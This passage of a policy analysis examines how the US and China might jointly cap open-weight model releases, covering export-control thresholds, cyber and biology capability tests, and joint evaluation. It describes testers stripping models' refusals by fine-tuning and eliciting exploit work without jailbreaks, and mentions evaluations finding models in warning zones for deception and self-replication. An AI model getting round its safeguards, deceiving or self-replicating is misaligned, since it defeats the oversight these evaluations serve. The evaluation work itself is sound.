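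Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check, since only the developer has full records of its training. The two governments would have to agree on whether to count later fine-tuning and how to treat distillation, since a developer that distills another model does not count the compute used to train the original.

### Number of parameters

A model's parameter count is easy to verify, because anyone with the weights can count the parameters. It also identifies the strongest Chinese models better than training compute does. ChinaTalk found four models from Chinese developers since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters: K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and the Qwen model in the example. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has since become the fifth.

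Developers can avoid the size test by using fewer parameters. In the example, a developer could cut the total from 2.4 trillion to 1.9 trillion by using fewer or smaller experts, keep the same 95 billion active, and avoid both the size and compute tests. The model would probably lose some quality, since the experts store much of what it has learned, but perhaps not enough to matter to most users. It would also be hard to prove that the developer had chosen 1.9 trillion to avoid the rule, because there are ordinary engineering reasons to prefer a smaller model.

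The 2 trillion figure will also go out of date. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next ones to pass 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. A threshold that four Chinese models crossed in October 2026 could cover most developers' flagships a year or two later. MOFCOM has promised to remove technology from the list once it is no longer advanced, but has not said how often it would review the figures.

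Raising the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because developers also learn to get better results from smaller models. In a few years a model with 1 trillion parameters may be more capable than K3 is today. Anyone worried about misuse would then have good reason to want a lower threshold, but anyone who mainly wanted to spare ordinary products would have good reason to want a higher one, so no single number could satisfy both.

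### Ranking among the world's top ten

Developers would find it harder to avoid the ranking criterion by shrinking a model. A 1.9-trillion-parameter model that performed as well as the best in the world would still need a licence. The criterion is also a relative threshold, so it would rise as other models improve, without a ministry having to update it.

The ranking threshold is also the vaguest of the three. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, but names none. ChinaTalk notes that ranking bodies often disagree because they use different tests and scoring methods. The rankings can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "others", and a place in the top ten in any one of these might be enough. A cheap model of middling ability could therefore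 need a licence because many people use it.

Including safety means a developer could need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest in the world. That makes no sense as a limit on dangerous releases, but it does if the ministries want to keep valuable technology in China, since a good method of making models safe is valuable.

A developer could still get round the criterion. Akin reads the ranking as applying at the time of export. If a developer published the weights on the day it announced a model, the model might have no public ranking yet, while a model offered through an API first would probably have several. The developer could also wait for rivals to overtake the model. Once the model had dropped out of every relevant top ten, the developer could export it freely if it was also below the compute and size thresholds. The criterion would then only delay the export, and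 not for long if rivals were improving quickly.

### Registration and the exceptions for open models

The thresholds were still a proposal when the consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by December 2026. But since 16 October, the announcement has required anyone exporting a listed technology to register with MOFCOM first, including for exports already under way on that date. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is gathering data before deciding what to license.

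Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

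Publishing weights is not listed among these cases, but a public licence does let people abroad use the technology. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release, according to ChinaTalk. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Neither company has a model on ChinaTalk's list of models over 2 trillion parameters. They may have registered because of the ranking criterion or another entry, or as a precaution.

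Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe registration as a way for the government to learn what companies are exporting and to prevent risks. Registering does not give a company a licence or approval under the future catalogue.

Two exceptions would greatly reduce the effect on open models once the catalogue is final. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Anyone could keep sharing K3, and the same should apply to K3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule takes effect.

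MOFCOM says open-source exports of new models would qualify for automatic licences and be approved almost as soon as the developer files. This implies that the first publication of a large model's weights counts as an export. Otherwise a developer could post the weights on a Chinese website, call them public and never need a licence.

It is unclear how automatic the licences would be. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the practical meaning of the process was uncertain. Colville thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese companies and global cloud providers to offer the companies' most capable open models. The risk is probably greatest for partnerships that start on the day of release, because a cloud provider that waits can download the published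 weights like anyone else. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of the eased procedures, and any of them could change in the final text.

### The rule as half of a shared limit

In its present form, the rule would do little to restrict open release. A Chinese developer that sold a 2.4-trillion-parameter model to a hospital in Singapore, to run on the hospital's own computers under a contract forbidding it to pass on the weights, would need an ordinary export licence. If the developer instead published the same weights for everyone, including criminal groups, it would get the licence automatically. A government worried mainly about misuse would apply the stricter licensing to open release.

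The arrangement makes more sense as protection for Chinese technology than as a safety measure. MOFCOM does give safety as a reason, and its concern about "non-state actors or malicious entities" is close to Bessent's. But the spokesperson's example was software that generates malicious code, which the catalogue lists separately without reference to model size. ChinaTalk includes the controls on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The biotechnology entries follow a similar pattern. According to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a company could not sell certain gene-therapy platforms abroad but could license them if ownership stayed in China.

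Chinese commentators mostly defend the proposal in these terms. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in a state-run newspaper, complains that American investment rules have pushed Chinese companies to move abroad, citing a video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its staff and technology to the United States. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, compares the listed technologies to family assets and says that China now has its own leverage against American chip controls. Neither commentary is a statement of government policy, but both fit the structure of the draft better than the safety explanation does.

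MOFCOM also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted as a forum for AI governance. A general preference for members would work against a shared limit, which would have to cover third countries too.

If negotiators tried to build on the draft, the choice of measure would largely decide which side gave something up. Chinese developers could accept a ban on publishing models above 10²⁶ FLOP today without withholding anything, because none of their models is known to have reached it. The leading American companies would also lose little, since they don't publish the weights of their flagship models. A limit at 2 trillion parameters would stop Moonshot from publishing another model the size of K3 but would have almost no effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer a compute limit and Washington a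 size limit, whatever either thought about the dangers. The ranking criterion would affect whichever country had the best open models, which for now is China.

The draft would create a legal category for the weights of very large models and require developers to file with a government office before publishing them. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a Straits Times column, that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. If the catalogue becomes final, MOFCOM could refuse open-source licences above the same thresholds, though it would first have to withdraw the promise of automatic approval. The United States has no comparable licence for publishing weights, so Washington would have to create one before the two countries' rules could match.

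## Thresholds set by dangerous capabilities

A limit on size can miss the most worrying models. GLM-5.3, which the Beijing developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is less than a sixth of the 2 trillion in China's draft export controls and about a ninth the size of Kimi K3. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has described the model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

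A capability threshold would limit the release of models based on what they can do, regardless of their size. Negotiators would have to agree on which harm to prevent, a proxy test for it, the testing conditions, and the result at which a developer may no longer publish the weights. Each choice affects which models the limit covers.

### From a harm to a pass mark

Testers in both countries check AI models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some also test for mass manipulation, or for behaviour that could lead to humans losing control of AI. A limit on open release may not need to cover all of these risks. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote guidelines for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines leave loss of control off their list of risks, citing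 a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

Testers can simulate a cyberattack fairly realistically. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Biological weapons are harder to test for, because no tester wants a model to help make one. Testers mostly ask written questions about laboratory work and infer from the answers how much the model could help.

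Whether a capability threshold would have barred Moonshot from publishing K3 depends on the pass mark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in July tests on The Last Ones, K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven. A rule barring any model that finished even once would have blocked K3's release, but a rule barring only models that finished at least half the time would have allowed it by a wide margin. AISI and CAISI did not suggest a pass mark. They concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gives it access, and noted that the simulation has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

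Testing conditions matter almost as much, because a test that gives every model the same number of tokens would understate what a cheap model offers to someone willing to keep trying. AISI allows each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts the cost of such a run, at the developers' advertised prices, at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

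Even the same test can give slightly different results for the same model. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2, while the joint assessment of K3, published a few weeks later, reports 24 percent for GLM-5.2. A change in the set-up may explain the difference, but if the limit were 23 percent, it would decide whether Z.ai could release the model's weights.

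### Why safeguards do not count

Testers can evaluate a closed model with its safeguards working, as customers will use it. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers should assess what someone could make it do without them.

Tse and colleagues describe four groups, from ordinary users, who run models as they find them, to organisations with money, data and staff comparable to the original developer's. Publishing a model's weights gives all four groups access at once. A skilled team can then strip the model's safeguards and post the result online, where ordinary users can download it, so an attacker does not have to remove the safeguards personally.

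Tse and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones. A closed model with a worrying ability may be acceptable if its developer can see who uses it and stop them, but nobody can do this for an open model with the same ability. They also say that no one has yet set out thresholds specific to open models, and they do not say in their own chapter on thresholds how much lower these should be. Z.ai endorsed the principle even though it is known for publishing weights.

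CAISI's tests show why ordinary refusal checks provide little information about an open model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used well-known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only through prompts, without altering the weights, and calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

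### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of this kind on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch.

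OpenAI first trained a version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests, and with some care its general ability stayed about the same. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity contests. It did not release any of the altered versions.

The biology results show that testing only the released model would be misleading. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model outscored human experts, who scored about 20 percent, but it remained clearly worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task.

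OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company used the results to answer. One was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The company compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had already judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High.

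OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, it found another open model that already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The altered version did somewhat better overall than the other open models, scoring about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on SecureBio's tests.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional contest problems, but within the margin of error, and it completed none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would have needed about 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional problems. Its failures came mostly from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, rather than from a lack of specialist knowledge.

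Wallace and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. This makes gpt-oss seem more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their finding that it added little risk. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio for some of the biology tests.

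The reassuring cyberattack result for gpt-oss did not hold for other open models for long. Eleven months later, K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack. K3 is much larger than gpt-oss and was tested on different simulations, but gpt-oss had been held back by general weaknesses that developers were working to fix anyway.

Chinese developers have begun to reduce their models' dangerous abilities before release. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had cut back the offensive cyber skills of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba had launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Unlike a size threshold, a capability threshold would reward such reductions.

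The reduction may not last after release. Tse and colleagues regard leaving hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because users cannot easily draw out knowledge the model never learned. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced. Halving the data may not be enough. A tester would still have to try to restore the missing skills before accepting that a developer had removed them.

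### Fixed levels of danger

An absolute threshold stays the same whatever other models can do. Chinese researchers already use thresholds of this kind. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with ordinary precautions.

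Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in July 2025 for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line for any risk, or the lower yellow line for cyberattacks. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

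A shared limit set at the red lines would have blocked none of the 18 models, but one set at the yellow lines could have blocked most of them. These results are now old. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, from two closed American models. Shanghai AI Lab's 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five risks and uses harder cyber scenarios, but it omits biological and chemical weapons.

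Tse and colleagues use the same colours to guide release decisions. Developers could publish a green model in full if it would still be acceptable after someone altered it. For a yellow model, they could stage the release, limit access to approved researchers, or offer an API while they decide whether to release the weights. They would suspend the release of a red model.

Their scheme is unusual in considering both the model's abilities and how well society could withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This would complicate a shared limit because the same model could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. Since published weights can spread to any country, the two governments would need to decide whose defences to count. Using the weakest country's defences would make the threshold very low, while using their own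 would expose other countries to a risk they had no part in accepting.

It is also hard to know where a fixed threshold should be, because a high test score does not always mean that a model helps people do harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners attempted tasks related to making a virus in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

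In the group with AI, 5.2 percent of participants completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it. The groups were about equal in size, so that is roughly four people against five. The AI users did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers registered their plan in advance, used independent judges, and describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer.

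The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Too few people in either group finished for it to be good evidence on smaller effects, and it provides little evidence about skilled users or models released since. By July 2025, at about the time of the models in the trial, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, which suggests that companies were setting their thresholds cautiously.

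Trials like this would be a better basis for a pass mark than written questions, but they are too slow to run on every release. The results came out in February 2026, more than half a year after the models did, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. A practical rule might therefore use quick tests to decide on each model and an occasional trial to check whether those tests are still valid.

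### The extra risk of one more release

A marginal threshold is based on what a release would add to the models, tools and information that people already have. Tse and colleagues argue that the added risk is minimal if an open model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, though they note that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. OpenAI's question about advancing the frontier of open models was a marginal test. Its first question was closer to an absolute test, though "meaningful" still implies a comparison with what a novice could do without the model.

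How much a release adds to dangerous capabilities depends on which models it is compared with. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open models but slightly behind o3. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology comparison, reasoning that an attacker could get similar help from the closed model by tricking it or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts. This comparison favors open release, since OpenAI can see the requests o3 receives and close accounts. An American negotiator who wanted a strict limit would compare a new model only with existing open ones, while a Chinese negotiator whose country's companies publish weights would want to count closed models too.

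The bigger weakness is that small increases add up. If the limit allowed any model that scored no more than 10 points above the best open model on ExploitBench, Moonshot could have published K3, which scored 32 percent, 8 points above GLM-5.2. Three more releases with the same gain would take open models to 56 percent without breaking the rule. That is about what CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose not to release generally because of its cyber skills. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

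A marginal limit would also weaken whenever a developer outside it published a strong model. If a French company released one, American and Chinese developers could publish equally dangerous models, since these would add no new danger. This might be sensible, because withholding them would achieve little, but it would let a single developer in a third country raise the threshold for both countries without their agreement.

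### Levels tied to other models

A relative threshold also depends on other models, but it is simpler to apply because testers compare one model's score with another's and do not need to estimate how much harm would follow.

The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule on exporting closed weights that was soon rescinded, reportedly exempted models weaker than the best open one. If the best open model scored 60 on some test, a company could export the weights of a closed model that scored 55 without a licence, but might need one for a model that scored 65. Once another developer published an open model that scored 70, the company could export both without a licence.

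The framework is a useful precedent for a moving threshold, but it would need changes to work for open release. It compared closed models with open ones. A rule that no one may publish a model better than the best open model would freeze open models at their present level. A limit on open release therefore has to compare open models with closed ones, which are usually stronger, and specify how far behind the open models must be.

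### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months. On Epoch's index of general ability, which combines many tests, the average gap since January was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on cyber skills only. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that the open models trailed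 closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller than this, since AISI did not try hard to bring out the open models' full ability.

In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models. In spring 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. For GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months, while CAISI's parent agency put it at around four.

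| Tester | Open model | Ability | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
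| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

Some of the variation comes from testing different models and skills, but two competent testers also disagree about the same skill in the same model. Other tests of GLM-5.3 differ too on how far it trails US models. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Anthropic's own Mythos. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical.

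Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known public software test and 19 points behind on one that CAISI had written and kept private. A relative threshold would also need private tests, since developers would otherwise have a strong motive to tune their models to the published questions.

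### An example with a 12-month delay

Suppose the two governments agreed that a developer could publish a model's weights only 12 months after a closed model first reached the same level. By AISI's figures, open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so the rule would delay releases by five to eight months.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, is an example of how this would work. Judged by AISI's short tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, so Z.ai would have had to wait until February 2027. Judged by The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, so Z.ai could have published it in late November 2026. The choice of test would have moved the date by more than two months, even with the same tester and the same closed company.

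The delay grows as open developers catch up. With the six- to ten-month gaps AISI measured in 2025, the same rule would have required a wait of two to six months, and a model a full year behind would not have to wait. During the delay, Z.ai could sell access to GLM-5.2 through its API, but companies that wanted to run the model on their own machines would get it only after Z.ai had replaced it with GLM-5.3. For comparison, Z.ai voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

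The delay would give defenders more time. AISI describes the gap as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This period is between four and seven months, and the rule would lengthen it to twelve. Some defenders would still not be ready. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, the problem is getting an existing fix to users quickly.

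A time limit suits biological weapons less well, because a defence may take far longer than a year to develop. Twelve months after the first closed model that could really help a novice make a dangerous virus, the rule would let developers release the weights of any model with the same ability. A sensible limit might therefore use a delay for cyber skills and a fixed capability level for biology, though the two countries would then have to negotiate two sets of tests instead of one.

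The governments would also have to agree on when the waiting period starts. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so the period could start on the day it finished training the model, the day it let others use it, or the day an outside tester measured it. The strongest closed models are American, so whichever date the governments chose, Beijing would be accepting a timetable that OpenAI and Anthropic largely control. It could reasonably suspect that a company might keep a model secret to hold back its Chinese competitors. If a Chinese open model ever overtook every closed one, the rule as stated would forbid its release until a year after a closed model caught up.

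## How the two sides could test models jointly

A limit based on dangerous capabilities would work only if both governments believed the test results. Joint testing could give them a reason to believe the results. Testers from the two countries could use agreed methods, share results or examine the same model, though some of these options need far more trust than others.

| Form of testing | What each side provides | What comes out | How it can fail |
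|---|---|---|---|
| Same public tests on published weights | Testers and computers | Two scores for one model | Small differences in set-up change the scores |
| Exchange of methods and results | Procedures, code, logs, scores | A way to interpret the other side's results | Each side leaves out what matters most, or helps its rival |
| Secret tests on the other side's model | Access to the model | A verdict without evidence | The other side doesn't believe it |
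| Access before release | The unpublished model | A verdict in time to stop a release | Theft, tampering or leaks |

None of the proposals for a shared limit explains how American and Chinese testers would test models jointly. The closest precedents come from a network, founded in 2024, of government institutes that evaluate AI models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

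The network has run at least three joint exercises, and no Chinese body is listed as a participant in any of them. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names nine participants in the second exercise, and the United States is not among them either. The exercises therefore show that close partners can test models together, but they are not evidence that the United States and China could.

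### Running the same public tests

The least demanding arrangement is for testers in both countries to download the same model and run the same published questions, so neither side has to hand over anything secret.

American, British and Singaporean testers jointly tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Americans recorded a score of 96.4 percent on a set of school maths problems, while the Singaporeans first got 89.9 percent. The teams met every week and compared their code and logs. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted its final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

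American testers scored the model at 82.7 on a reading test and British testers scored it at 73.3, though neither had made a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. The United States and China would find such a difference much harder to settle. A laboratory that suspects a model is dangerous will probably work harder to bring out its abilities than one that hopes to show it is safe, and both can truthfully say they ran the same test. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance how much effort to put into bringing out a model's abilities. Registering their methods before testing, as the network's members discussed, would help.

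The third exercise came closer to the tests that a release limit would need. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on simulated hacking puzzles. They used test software written by CAISI, although the United States is not listed as a participant. The testers varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. A setting that makes answers more random hurt one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of test had the largest effect by far.

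Chance also affected the results. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39.

### How two honest laboratories could disagree

Suppose the two governments agree to bar the release of any model that completes a simulated network attack in at least half its attempts. An American and a Chinese laboratory each test the same model ten times. One records three successes and clears the model, while the other records six and bars it. These numbers are realistic. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they compared it with two closed models that had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

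Ten attempts are weak evidence of how often a model would succeed in the long run. A 95 percent confidence interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit a result. For three successes in ten, the range is about 7 to 65 percent, and for six it is about 26 to 88 percent. Both ranges include 50 percent, so neither laboratory has shown whether the model's true success rate is above or below that. Pooling the results gives nine successes in 20, but the range is still about 23 to 68 percent.

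If the model's true rate were 40 percent, each laboratory would have a 37 percent chance of seeing five or more successes, so the two would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. With 100 attempts each, they would disagree only about 5 percent of the time. At the prices AISI quotes, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so cost would not be an obstacle. But the laboratories would still often disagree about a model with a true rate very close to 50 percent, however many attempts they made.

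The governments would also have to decide who has the burden of proof. If a developer had to show that its model was below the mark, the whole range would have to lie under 50 percent, so the model could finish at most once in ten attempts. If a government had to show that the model was above the mark, the model would have to finish at least nine times before anyone could bar it. K3, which finished once, would pass under either rule. The two closed models would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, so agreeing on a pass mark of 50 percent would not be enough to settle whether they passed.

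### Exchanging methods and results

Each side could also test its own models and share its methods and results with the other. Both governments are closest to this form, since Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. MacCarthy and Schonander would include red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

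The network's first guidance document, finished in 2026, covers how to choose tests, which settings to keep the same, how to bring out a model's full ability and what logs to keep. The document is public, so Shanghai AI Lab could follow it without China joining the network. If the lab did, American readers could judge whether a low score came from a weak model or inadequate testing.

The drawback is that good test methods have other uses. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also improve it. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also help someone who wanted to develop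 that ability in a model.

Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than written procedures or verification methods, though they don't advise against it. They see limited risk in writing question sets together and in sharing the general-purpose software that runs tests. The risk also depends on what is being tested. Two countries can compare how often their models invent facts without revealing anything sensitive, but they can't do the same for how well their models attack power grids.

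According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks, and the techniques they used to get past a model's safeguards. Withholding these details helps prevent misuse and stops developers from training their models on the questions. But the other side would then see a score of 30 percent without knowing how hard the questions were.

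The two sides might also share results from tests of different risks. Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai. Leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance, and several people at the conference said American chip controls leave them with less computing power for tests. American officials who want data on whether a model helps with viruses could instead receive results on banned political topics.

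### Secret tests on the other side's models

Each government could instead keep its questions secret and run them on the other country's models. The United States already has some of the means to do this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that sets up a classified benchmark for cyber skills. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

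Secret tests reveal nothing about weapons, but the other side has to trust the results without being able to check them. If Moonshot's next model failed a secret American test, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the test was designed to make it fail, because Moonshot's main competitors are American. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese test that cleared the model.

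Both sides could build some confidence by running their secret tests on the same ten or so models that are already public and exchanging only the rankings. If the Americans and the Chinese ranked K3, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss in the same order, each would have some reason to believe the other's verdict on a new model, and neither would have revealed its test questions. Bucknall and colleagues also cite early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private, and an older precedent for limited disclosure, the Open Skies Treaty. Its members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

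American testers can download China's strongest models, but Chinese testers cannot download Claude or GPT. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

A fixed threshold for open models would avoid this problem, because nobody would need to test closed ones. If the threshold instead moved with the best closed models, China would have to trust American measurements of those models or send its test questions through an API, where the developer could read them.

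### What open weights make easier

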